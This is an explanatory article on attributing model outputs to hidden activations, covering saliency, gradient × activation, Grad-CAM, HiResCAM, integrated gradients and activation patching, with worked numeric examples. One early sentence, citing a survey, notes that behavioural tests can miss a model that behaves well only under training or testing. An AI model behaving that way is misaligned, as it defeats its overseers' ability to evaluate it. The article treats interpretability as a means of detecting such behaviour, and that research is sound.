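# Linear attribution of hidden activations to outputs and where it breaks

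## What does it mean to credit a hidden activation for an output?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the layer before it. The numbers between the input and the output are the hidden activations. A hidden activation may be a single number, such as the value of one neuron, or a vector treated as one unit, such as the output of a whole channel in an image network. Attribution gives each activation a score for its share in producing a particular output. Linear attribution treats everything after the activation as if it were a linear function, and usually computes the score by multiplying the activation by the gradient of the output with respect to the activation.

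*Building Bridges, Not Walls* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) sorts attribution methods by whether they score a model's input, its training data or its internal components, such as hidden activations, and argues that much the same techniques serve all three. Early work mostly scored the input, producing a heatmap over the pixels of an image. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) criticises this approach because a pixel's meaning depends on its neighbours, its value is sensitive to changes in brightness, and it is far removed from a concept like "labrador retriever". The hidden layers of GoogLeNet, the image classifier in that article, contain detectors for things like floppy ears. Asking whether the floppy-ear detector mattered for the classification is closer to what a person wants to know.

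Scoring hidden activations is also useful in language models because a list of the words that influenced an answer doesn't show what the model did with them. Two models could depend on the same word, one because it recalls a fact and the other because it copies a phrase. Scores for hidden activations are evidence about the computation. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) tie the demand for such evidence to safety, since tests of behaviour alone can miss a model that behaves well only under training or testing. Researchers also use the scores to support claims about circuits, the sets of components said to carry out a behaviour. Zhang and Wang (2026) therefore warn in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that systematic errors in the scores can lead to wrong conclusions about mechanisms.

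### Cutting the network in two

We can cut a network into two parts at a hidden layer. For a fixed input, the first part produces a list of activations, h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, and the second part computes the output as a function of that list.

The last layer of a classifier produces one number, called a logit, for each class. The last layer of a language model produces a logit for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Attribution explains a single number, the output metric M. For a classifier, M might be the logit for "labrador retriever". For a language model completing "The Colosseum is in", it might be the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris".

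Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) trust this logit difference more than the other metrics they compare in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so the zero point of a single logit is arbitrary, but the constant cancels when one logit is subtracted from another. The effect of a component that raises the logits of all city names equally also cancels. Probabilities are harder to divide into shares because adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

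The gradient of M with respect to an activation is the rate at which M changes when that activation changes slightly and the others in its layer stay fixed. Standard software computes the gradients for every activation in a network in one backward pass, which is the main reason gradients are so popular for attribution.

### The case where credit is exact

Suppose that only a weighted sum comes after the cut:

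M = 2h₁ − h₂ + 0.5h₃

Suppose the output is M = 2h₁ − h₂ + 0.5h₃, and on some input the activations are 3, 4 and 2, so M = 6 − 4 + 1 = 3. The gradient of M with respect to each activation is its weight, and multiplying weight by activation gives credits of 6, −4 and 1, which add up to M. Each credit also equals the amount M falls when that activation is set to zero. Setting h₁ to zero lowers M by exactly 6, whether or not h₂ is already zero.

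These credits measure each activation against a baseline of zero. A common alternative is the activation's value on another input. The credit is then the weight times the difference between the two values.

| Activation | Weight | Value | Credit against zero | Value on another input | Credit against that input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| h₂ | −1 | 4 | −4 | 4 | 0 |
| h₃ | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 6 | −2 |
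| Total | | M = 3 | 3 | M = 1 | 2 |

The second set of credits adds up to 2, the change in M from the other input to this one. Now h₂ gets nothing, because it has the same value on both inputs, and the credit for h₃ has changed sign. Both columns are correct. They answer different comparisons, and a score without a stated baseline is incomplete even in this easy case. (If the sum also had a constant term, it would belong to no activation, and the credits would still add up to the change from the baseline.)

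*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that on a linear model, any scoring rule that meets three conditions must equal the gradient times the input. The conditions are completeness (the scores add up to the change from the baseline), linearity (the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores), and a sensitivity condition that ties a feature's score to whether the output depends on it. The same algebra applies to a hidden layer when we cut the network there and treat the layer's activations as the inputs.

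Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, compared four gradient-based methods and one that deletes inputs one at a time. They proved that the attribution scores correctly predict the effect of deleting any subset of inputs only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task, and that all five methods then give the same scores. One of their trained networks, a very shallow classifier of film reviews, came close to behaving linearly, with each word contributing almost independently of its context.

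### What nonlinear layers take away

Most networks include nonlinear steps, because without them a stack of layers would compute only a single weighted sum, however deep it was.

The simplest interaction is a product, M = h₁ × h₂. With h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 2, the output is 6. Setting either activation to zero lowers M by 6, so crediting each activation with the drop it causes gives 12 units of credit for an output of 6. This happens because the effect of h₁ depends on h₂, and no single number for h₁ can express that. Ancona and colleagues argue more generally that one score per feature leaves too few degrees of freedom to capture interactions.

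For a nonlinear function, the gradient also describes the function's behavior only at one point. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives the example of a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as the variable goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. When the variable is 2, the gradient is zero, so it gives the variable no credit, although setting the variable to 0 would drop the output from 1 to 0.

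### Three questions under one name

The word "attribution" covers at least three different questions about an activation.

Crediting a hidden activation for an output can refer to sensitivity, contribution or replacement. Sensitivity is how much the output would change if the activation changed slightly, which the gradient measures exactly. Contribution is how much of the difference between the actual output and the baseline output is due to the activation, so the scores of the activations should add up to that difference. Replacement is what the output would be if the activation had another specific value and the later layers ran again.

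Sensitivity and contribution can rank the inputs of even a linear model in opposite orders, and both rankings can be correct. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, someone's capital in ten years will be 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. They have put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, for a final total of 115,000. The total is more sensitive to the second investment, which returns almost ten times as much per dollar, so the next dollar should go there. But the first investment contributes more, 105,000 of the total compared with 10,000 from the second.

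Contribution and replacement agree in a linear model, since both equal the weight times the difference from the baseline. They differ for the product above. With activations h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 2, the sensitivities are 2 for h₁ and 3 for h₂. Replacing either activation with zero lowers the output by 6. Contributions relative to zero must add up to 6, and an even split of 3 each is the most defensible, since the output is zero if either factor is zero. The score of h₁ is therefore 2, 3 or 6, depending on whether it measures sensitivity, contribution or replacement, and a reported "importance" is hard to interpret unless the paper specifies which one it is.

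### Activation patching

Activation patching measures the effect of replacing an activation directly, by making the replacement and observing the output. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the usual steps with a pair of prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt but overwrites one component's activation with the saved value. The later layers are recomputed from the altered activation. The component's effect is the resulting change in the output metric, here the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris".

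In symbols, if a is the activation on the Colosseum prompt and a + δ its value on the Louvre prompt, the effect is

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

with the rest of the prompt and the model held fixed. Nothing in this formula assumes that M is linear.

The saved value is the baseline. Researchers also replace activations with zeros (zero ablation) or with their average over a dataset (mean ablation). Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer to use a second prompt, partly because zero has no special meaning for most activations and partly because a second prompt lets researchers control what the experiment tests. The Colosseum and Louvre prompts are both in English and ask about the location of a landmark, so a component that represents only those facts has nearly the same value on both prompts, and patching it has little effect. Patching in activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would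 instead locate where the model represents the language. A patching result always depends on the chosen pair of prompts, and patching has other limits as a test, but it measures the effect of the replacement exactly.

This takes a lot of computation, because each component needs its own forward pass on every prompt. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, work with models of up to 32 billion parameters, which have tens of thousands of components in each layer. A model with 60 layers of 20,000 neurons, for example, would need 1.2 million forward passes for one prompt and 120 million for a hundred.

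The linear estimate replaces Δ with the gradient times δ. It needs two forward passes, to get the two sets of activations, and one backward pass to estimate Δ for all components at once. In practice, according to Zhang and Wang, researchers screen the whole model with approximations like this, which take little compute, and then intervene directly on a short list of components. If the estimate for a component is wrongly near zero, researchers may never test that component directly.

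### The parts of a transformer

Most recent work concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer keeps one vector for each input token and passes these vectors through a sequence of blocks, each made up of an attention layer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer.

The residual stream is the running sum at the centre of this design. It starts as a vector that represents the token, and each layer adds its output to the sum. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel that all layers use to exchange information and that does no processing itself. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the sum into logits.

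An attention head moves information from one token's position to another's. It multiplies the residual stream at each position by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score for how relevant the second token is to the first. Softmax turns a token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so scores of 2 and 0 become weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. Two of these steps are nonlinear. The softmax lowers the other weights when one rises, and the head multiplies weights by values, which is another form of the product in the earlier example.

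Layer normalisation rescales the residual stream before other parts of the model use it. RMSNorm, a variant, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned constant; the older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean. Because the divisor depends on every entry, a change to one component's output alters the scale of all the others.

An MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. In most of this literature, a neuron is one of the numbers that the second matrix multiplies, and its value sets how much of one fixed vector the layer adds to the stream. A layer typically has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

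Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to use in explanations. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a smaller model trained to rebuild activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction is called an SAE feature and ideally represents one concept. Researchers can compute attribution scores for features just as they do for neurons and attention heads.

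### Direct and total effect

A component of a transformer can influence the model's output in two ways. The component adds its result to the residual stream, which the final matrix converts into logits. Later layers also take that result as part of their input, which changes what they add to the stream. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses interventions to define the corresponding effects. The total effect of changing an activation is the change in the model's output when everything downstream responds. The direct effect is the change when every other component keeps its earlier value. The indirect effect is the change that occurs only through the other components.

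To measure a direct effect, *Successor Heads* (2023) subtracts a head's output from the residual stream at the end of the model and adds the replacement there, so the change doesn't pass through any later layers. Ordinary activation patching measures the total effect, and the linear estimate approximates it when the gradient flows back through all the later layers.

*Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) points out that, under a common set of definitions, the total effect is guaranteed to equal the direct effect plus the indirect effect only in linear models.

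The two effects can also differ greatly in size. In a toy case adapted from McGrath and colleagues, the output is the sum of an early component, with value 5, and a later one that stays at 0 unless the early one is removed, when it rises to 5. Removing the early component with the later one frozen at 0 lowers the output from 5 to 0, so the direct effect is −5. If the later component can respond, the output stays at 5, so the total effect is zero. McGrath and colleagues found something similar when they replaced the outputs of whole layers in a 7-billion-parameter language model on factual prompts. They had expected total effects to be at least as large as direct ones, since damage to a layer should also harm the layers that depend on it. But for most layers and prompts the total effect was smaller, because later layers changed their outputs in ways that partly made up for the loss.

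## How do saliency, gradient × activation and Grad-CAM assign credit?

Saliency, gradient × activation and Grad-CAM all start from the gradients of the output metric M with respect to the activations in one layer. Saliency keeps only the magnitude of each gradient. Gradient × activation multiplies each gradient by its activation, and Grad-CAM averages the gradients over each channel before multiplying. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2024) puts all three in one family, separate from integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a baseline.

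### Saliency

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought saliency to deep image classifiers. They started from a linear classifier, whose score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The size of each weight shows how important that pixel is to the class. A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel, but its score is close to linear for small changes around a particular image, so they used the gradient at that image in place of the weights. Each pixel in a colour image has three gradients, one per colour value, and they took the largest absolute value as the pixel's saliency.

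At a hidden layer the formula is

saliency of hᵢ = |∂M/∂hᵢ|

Saliency measures sensitivity. Simonyan and colleagues interpret a high value to mean that the pixel needs to change the least to affect the class score the most. The formula doesn't include the activation's size, so a floppy-ear detector that detects no ear can have the highest saliency in its layer, because the class score would rise quickly if an ear appeared. Taking the absolute value also gives the same saliency to an activation that raises the output and one that lowers it.

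They expected the most sensitive pixels to lie on the object, and entered a 2013 contest for locating objects in ImageNet photographs, which were labelled with 1,000 classes. Their network had been trained only on class labels, not object locations. Boxes drawn from its saliency maps had an error rate of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner. Gradients clearly carry information about where an object is, but a map can mark where the object is without showing which parts of it the network used.

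### Gradient × activation

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, found that multiplying the gradient by the input gave much better maps than the gradient alone. They explained the product as an estimate of what would happen if the input were zero, and the same derivation works for a hidden activation. Suppose an activation has the value h and we want to know the effect of setting it to a baseline b, with the rest of its layer fixed. A first-order Taylor expansion extends the tangent line at h as far as b:

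M(b) ≈ M(h) + (b − h) × M′(h)

Rearranging gives

M(h) − M(b) ≈ (h − b) × M′(h)

The left side is the drop in output that activation patching would measure. The right side is gradient × activation, which becomes h × M′(h) when the baseline is zero.

For a smooth function, the estimate exceeds the true drop by ½M″(c)(h − b)², where M″ is the second derivative and c is some value between b and h. If M = h² and h = 3, the gradient is 6 and the estimated effect of setting h to zero is 18, but the true drop is 9. With a baseline of 1.5, the estimate is 9 and the true drop is 6.75, so halving the distance cuts the error to a quarter. Many image networks instead use the ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network of ReLUs and weighted sums is linear between its corners, the points where its slope changes, so all the error comes from corners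 between h and b.

The scores can add up correctly even when they are individually wrong. If the later layers contain ReLUs but no constant terms, doubling every activation in the layer doubles the output, and the products of gradient and activation sum exactly to M. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes credit backwards from each neuron to its inputs in proportion to their weighted values. Shrikumar and colleagues also showed that this method reduces to gradient × input in piecewise linear networks if the constant terms are included when calculating the proportions.

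In one experiment in the DeepLIFT paper, a network learned to recognise DNA sequences that contain both the pattern GATA and the pattern CAGATG. Gradient × input missed GATA, while DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron with its value on a reference input, found both. The paper explains such misses by saturation, where gradients are close to zero at inputs that matter.

Tests against actual removal are more favourable to gradient × activation. *Pruning* a network means deleting parts of it, ideally those that matter least, to save computation. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016) compared several quick methods of ranking channels against an "oracle" ranking, made by deleting each channel and measuring the change in training loss. The first-order Taylor estimate agreed best with the oracle, both within layers and across them. In *Importance Estimation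 for Neural Network Pruning* (2019), a second-order estimate for ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, correlated only slightly better with the oracle than the first-order one. These results support using gradient × activation to rank components by their average effect on the loss. They are weaker evidence about the score of one channel on one image, because errors that differ between images can cancel in an average.

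### Grad-CAM

Convolutional networks apply the same detectors at every position in an image. Each detector produces a channel, which is a grid of activations with one value per position. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) wanted a heatmap of the positions that support a class. They mainly used the last convolutional layer, where detectors respond to things like object parts and the grid still records where those parts are.

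If hₖ(p) is the activation of channel k at position p, the calculation has two steps:

wₖ = average over all positions p of ∂M/∂hₖ(p)

heat(p) = ReLU(Σₖ wₖ hₖ(p))

The first step gives each channel one weight, and the second adds up the weighted channels at each position and sets negative totals to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues call the weight a "partial linearization" of the rest of the network. Using one weight per channel treats the channel's effect on the class as the same everywhere in the image. The weights are also vulnerable to saturation because they are ordinary gradients, as *Expected Grad-CAM* (Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues, 2024) points out.

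Grad-CAM's single weight per channel comes from an older method, class activation mapping (CAM). CAM works only for networks that end with global average pooling, which replaces each channel with its average over all positions, followed by one linear layer. That layer gives each channel one weight for each class. Grad-CAM replaces this weight with the average gradient, so it works on any convolutional network without retraining.

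### All three methods on one layer

Suppose a layer has two channels, A and B, and two positions, left and right, and the output is a weighted sum of its activations. The gradients are then the weights, and we know each activation's correct contribution relative to zero.

| | A, left | A, right | B, left | B, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Gradient | 3 | −1 | 4 | 0 |
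| Saliency | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Gradient × activation | 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Channel's average gradient | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Average gradient × activation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The output is M = 3 − 1 + 0 + 0 = 2. Gradient × activation gives the correct contributions. Saliency is highest for channel B on the left, whose activation is zero.

Channel A has activations of [1, 1] and gradients of [3, −1]. Its average gradient is 1, so Grad-CAM gives both positions equal credit, although the left one adds 3 to the output and the right one subtracts 1. Adding channel B makes the error worse, because the complete map is then 1 on the left and 5 on the right. Setting both channels' activations to zero on the left would lower M from 2 to −1, while doing the same on the right would raise it to 3. Grad-CAM therefore gives the most credit to the position that counts against the class, even though everything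 after this layer is linear.

The error comes from averaging before multiplying. For one channel with gradients g(p) and activations h(p), whose averages are ḡ and h̄, the correct total is

Σₚ g(p)h(p) = ḡ Σₚ h(p) + Σₚ (g(p) − ḡ)(h(p) − h̄)

Grad-CAM keeps the first term on the right and omits the second, which measures how the gradient and activation vary together across positions. For channel A the omitted term is zero, so Grad-CAM gets the correct total of 2 but distributes it incorrectly across positions. For channel B the omitted term is −4, because the channel is active only where its activation has no effect, so Grad-CAM credits the channel with 4 instead of 0.

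### HiResCAM

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed leaving out the average:

heat(p) = Σₖ ∂M/∂hₖ(p) × hₖ(p)

This is gradient × activation, summed over the channels at each position. In the example, it correctly gives 3 on the left and −1 on the right. The proof covers any convolutional network in which a single linear layer follows the last convolutional layer. In these networks, the products are the terms that the network adds to compute the class score.

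Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree when global average pooling and one linear layer follow the chosen layer. If a channel has P positions and a class weight of w, its gradient is w/P at every position, so averaging the gradients changes nothing. ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets all end this way, so the objection to Grad-CAM doesn't apply at their last convolutional layer, though it does apply at earlier ones. It also applies to networks such as VGG-16, which has three dense layers (each connecting every input to every output) after its convolutions. HiResCAM has no guarantee there either, since the later layers are nonlinear.

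Draelos and Carin compared HiResCAM and Grad-CAM on versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the pooling step, where the two methods differ. They trained the models on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with outlined objects. They report that the distance between the HiResCAM map and the locations the model used was zero for every class, while the distance for Grad-CAM was above zero for every class. This isn't an independent test, because their proof makes the HiResCAM map the ground truth.

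Draelos and Carin also asked crowd workers to compare the two maps for 250 pairs of an image and a class. For most classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM highlight to be bigger, rounder and more focused on the named object, even though Grad-CAM was less accurate. For the ResNet, Grad-CAM's map also overlapped more with the outlined objects, at 31.8% against 29.1% for the other map. Draelos and Carin argue that overlap with an object should never be used to measure correctness, because a network might recognise boats by the water around them, and a correct map would then highlight the water.

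This weakens part of the original case for Grad-CAM. Selvaraju and colleagues reported that it located objects better than saliency on VGG-16. When each method had one guess, Grad-CAM's error rate was 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for saliency. The comparison shows that Grad-CAM is useful for finding objects, but it can't show that the network relied on the highlighted regions.

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) modified VGG-16 so that the bottom 9 of the 14 rows in its last convolutional layer had no connection to the dense layers. The bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, couldn't affect the output, so their correct attribution is zero. The network still reached 87% top-five accuracy. Grad-CAM highlighted areas in that part of the image anyway. The gradients in the disconnected rows are zero, but each channel's average includes gradients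 from the connected rows, and Grad-CAM multiplies the channel's activations everywhere by that average. HiResCAM gives the disconnected rows exactly zero. Several successors to Grad-CAM, including Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, also use one weight per channel.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that, in a simpler network with random weights and more than 20 channels, the expected Grad-CAM heat is positive even in a disconnected region, as long as that part of the image isn't blank. This is partly because the final ReLU sets negative sums to zero. With random weights, the sum at a position is as likely to be negative as positive, so removing the negative values leaves a positive average.

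### What the final ReLU and the enlargement hide

Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU to show only the features that support the class. They thought that negative positions probably belonged to other classes, and their maps located objects less well without it. The ReLU comes after the sum over channels, so a position where one channel adds 5 and another subtracts 6 becomes zero, just like a position where nothing was active. If M is the difference between two logits, the negative values are the evidence for the second class, and the ReLU removes them. Software then usually rescales the map to run from 0 to 1, so the brightest spot looks the same whether its credit was large or tiny.

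Finally, the software stretches the map over the image. This assumes that the activation at each position depends on the patch of image underneath it. The area that can affect an activation, its receptive field, is often much larger. For the usual image of 224 by 224 pixels, the last convolutional layer has a grid of 14 by 14 positions in VGG-16 and 7 by 7 in ResNet-50. The software library released with *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) lists a receptive field 483 pixels wide for the final layer of ResNet-50, with neighbouring positions 32 pixels apart. Every position in the 7 by 7 grid can therefore depend on any pixel in the image.

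The assumption is more accurate than it looks from those numbers. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that pixels' influence within a receptive field follows a bell curve and that the effective receptive field fills only a fraction of the theoretical one. Still, in the modified VGG-16, only the top 5 of the grid's 14 rows (36%) affect the output, but those rows can respond to pixels in the top 76% of the image. Even a map that credited every activation perfectly would, once stretched to the image's size, leave much of that usable area blank.

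These problems make disagreements between maps hard to interpret. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* shows a photograph of a dog with a book, which VGG-16 classifies as a greyhound. The gradient map highlights the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM highlights only the book's area. The network may have used the book, or Grad-CAM may have credited the wrong area, and we can't tell which from the two maps alone.

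### Credit for channels and positions

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* applied gradient × activation to the hidden layers of GoogLeNet and showed the credit at those layers, with a picture of what each detector responds to. Summing the products over all positions gives a channel's credit, and summing them over all channels gives a position's credit. In the two-channel example, the channels get 2 and 0 and the positions get 3 and −1, and both pairs add up to the output of 2. Neither set of totals shows which detector mattered at which position. The article also used hidden activations as the output metric, to trace which earlier channels supported a later one.

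To assign credit to positions, the article changed the gradient of max pooling, a step that keeps only the largest activation in each small window. The true gradient goes entirely to that activation, and this produced noise and checkerboard patterns in the maps. The article instead divided the gradient among the activations in each window in proportion to their size, and separately cancelled the checkerboards.

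Suppose a max-pooling window contains activations of 5 and 4, so the output is 5. The true gradients are 1 and 0, which give credits of 5 and 0. Dividing the gradient in proportion to the activations gives 5/9 and 4/9, and credits of about 2.8 and 1.8. Setting the larger activation to zero would lower the output by only 1, to 4, and setting the smaller one to zero would change nothing. Neither set of credits matches these effects. The changed rule makes a smoother map, but its credits no longer add up to 5, and it no longer uses the actual network's gradient. The article presents the change as a way to keep noise from dominating its demonstrations.

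It also considers whether attribution makes sense at all when activations interact, since the credit may depend on the order in which they change. It argues that attribution between adjacent layers is on "firm grounding" because the mapping between them is essentially linear. This is true if the target is the weighted sum inside a neuron, before the ReLU. After the ReLU it can fail. Take a neuron with the output

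y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 4)

and inputs of 3 and 3, so y = 2. Gradient × activation credits each input with 3, for a total of 6. Setting either input to zero lowers y by 2, and setting the other to zero as well has no further effect. Whichever input goes first gets all the credit, so the order matters even within a single layer. For a baseline of 2.5 instead of zero, the estimate for one input is exact, because the neuron stays above its threshold. So attribution between adjacent layers is reliable for changes that don't turn a ReLU on or off, and a baseline of zero is often too far away for that.

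In GoogLeNet, even "adjacent" layers can have several operations between them, because the layers in the article's diagrams, such as mixed4d, are blocks with parallel branches. Some branches contain two convolutions with a ReLU between them, and one contains max pooling. For layers further apart, the article gives no measurements, only its creators' experience that credit to features near the output is more consistent than credit to the input.

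### Contributions compared with activations in ResNet-50

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) measured how hidden contributions change through a whole network. They scored hidden neurons in blocks throughout ResNet-50 on all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set, using the logit of the network's top class as the output metric. They tried gradient × activation, which they describe as prone to noise, but used integrated gradients with ten steps for their main results. That took 4.1 hours, compared with 1.3 hours for a version of gradient × activation. They then summed each channel's scores over all positions.

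An activation shows how strongly a detector responded, and a contribution estimates the effect of that response on the output. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, but contributions can be, so a highly active channel may be lowering the score. It may also have no effect, like channel B on the right in the earlier example. Melander and colleagues found that contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations at every layer they measured, and became more concentrated with depth. Some of this concentration is built into the calculation, because a product is zero whenever either factor is zero.

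In early layers, a channel with large positive contributions at some positions usually had large negative ones at others, but this pattern weakened in later layers. Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight, so it can't represent a channel that raises the class score at some positions and lowers it at others. This suggests that averaging the gradients over positions distorts the attribution more in early layers, where Selvaraju and colleagues had already noticed that Grad-CAM maps distinguished classes less well.

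Melander and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder on the contributions to find groups of channels that act together, and another on the activations for comparison. To test the groups, they found the one most correlated with a class and deleted its most prominent channels. For the class "black widow", they chose channels from the two most correlated groups, and deleting 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on that class while leaving others largely unaffected. Across all 1,000 classes, removing the network's ability to recognise a class took fewer deletions with groups based on contributions than with groups based on activations.

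The advantage also appeared in ViT-B, a transformer for images, though deletions were less effective overall. In its deeper half, deleting groups based on residual-stream activations harmed other classes more than the intended one. A channel can evidently carry information about a class without helping the model choose it. The deletions are good evidence that contributions identify useful groups of channels better than activations do. But they don't test the scores of individual channels, which could be too high for some members of a group and too low for others.

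The table compares the three methods with a baseline of zero.

| Method | Calculation at a hidden layer | What it measures | When it gives exact contributions | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | Absolute value of the gradient | Sensitivity to a small change | Not designed to | The sign and the size of the activation |
| Gradient × activation | Gradient times activation | Estimated effect of setting the activation to zero | When the rest of the network is linear | Curvature and thresholds between the activation and zero |
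| Grad-CAM | Average gradient of each channel times its activations, summed over channels, negatives dropped | Estimated support for a class at each position | At positions with positive totals, when global average pooling and one linear layer follow | Differences in gradient within a channel, and negative totals |

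## What do integrated gradients add inside a network?

Gradient × activation goes wrong when the slope at an activation's actual value differs from the slope on the way to the baseline. Integrated gradients replace that single slope with its average over the whole way. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* introduced the method for inputs, but it works the same way on a hidden layer. Draw a straight line from the layer's baseline activations b to its actual activations h, and let t run from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual values. The score of activation i is

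IGᵢ = (hᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ gᵢ(t) dt

where gᵢ(t) is the gradient ∂M/∂hᵢ at the point b + t(h − b). Because t covers an interval of length 1, the integral is the average gradient along the line.

In the earlier example of saturation, gradient × activation is 0 for a variable with the value 2, because the function is flat beyond 1. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the line from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is ½ and the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the full change in output.

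The scores always add up to the change in output, and the proof is short. Let f(t) = M(b + t(h − b)) be the output at each point of the line. By the chain rule,

f′(t) = Σᵢ (hᵢ − bᵢ) gᵢ(t)

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 shows that the scores sum to f(1) − f(0) = M(h) − M(b). This also holds in a ReLU network as long as the line from b to h crosses the network's corners and doesn't run along one.

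In practice, software replaces the integral with an average over m evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ ≈ (hᵢ − bᵢ) × (1/m) × [gᵢ(1/m) + gᵢ(2/m) + … + gᵢ(1)]

With m = 1, this is gradient × activation. The earlier neuron y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 4) outputs 2 when both inputs are 3, but gradient × activation gave credits totalling 6. On the line from zero, the neuron stays off until t = ⅔, so the average gradient is ⅓ and each input should get 1. Ten steps give each input 1.2, and twenty give 1.05. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total score within 5% of the actual change in output, although a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. It recommends comparing the two and adding steps if they disagree. This check doesn't detect errors that cancel between activations.

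### The axioms and the uniqueness claim

The case for integrated gradients rests largely on axioms, which are properties that any attribution method supposedly ought to have. Besides completeness and linearity, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* lists four:

- Sensitivity: if only one variable differs from the baseline and the output changes, that variable gets a non-zero score.
- Dummy: a variable that the function doesn't depend on gets zero.
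- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same scores.
- Symmetry: two interchangeable variables with equal values and equal baselines get equal scores.

Plain gradients fail sensitivity, as the saturation example shows. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation fail implementation invariance because they pass credit back through each layer by rules that depend on how the network is built. Implementation invariance guarantees less for hidden neurons than for inputs. It covers only the part of the network after those neurons, and two networks with identical outputs can have quite different hidden neurons.

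Integrating the gradient along any path from the baseline to the actual values, not just the straight line, gives complete scores. Procedures that do this are called path methods. The 2017 paper claims that path methods are the only ones that satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance, and that the straight line is the only single path that also preserves symmetry. It acknowledges that averages over several paths can satisfy all the axioms too. The Shapley–Shubik method, for example, averages over every order in which the variables could switch from baseline to actual value. If M = min(h₁, h₂), with h₁ = 1, h₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give all the credit to h₁ because it is smaller along the whole line, while Shapley–Shubik gives each variable ½. The paper calls the preference between these answers "somewhat subjective".

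Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn showed in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) that the first part of the uniqueness claim is false. The claim relied on a theorem from economics about sharing the cost of a project among its users. In that setting, more demand never lowers the cost and nobody pays a negative share, so the theorem covers only functions that never decrease and scores that are never negative. Neural networks violate both assumptions because their outputs can decrease as an input increases and their attribution scores can be negative.

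The gap allows paths that double back. Suppose M = h₁ × h₂ and both activations go from 0 to 1. One path raises h₁, raises h₂, lowers h₁, lowers h₂, and then raises h₁ and then h₂ again. Integrating along this path gives h₁ a score of −1 and h₂ a score of 2. The scores add up to the correct total of 1, and the method satisfies the four axioms, but h₁ gets a negative score even though raising it never lowers the output.

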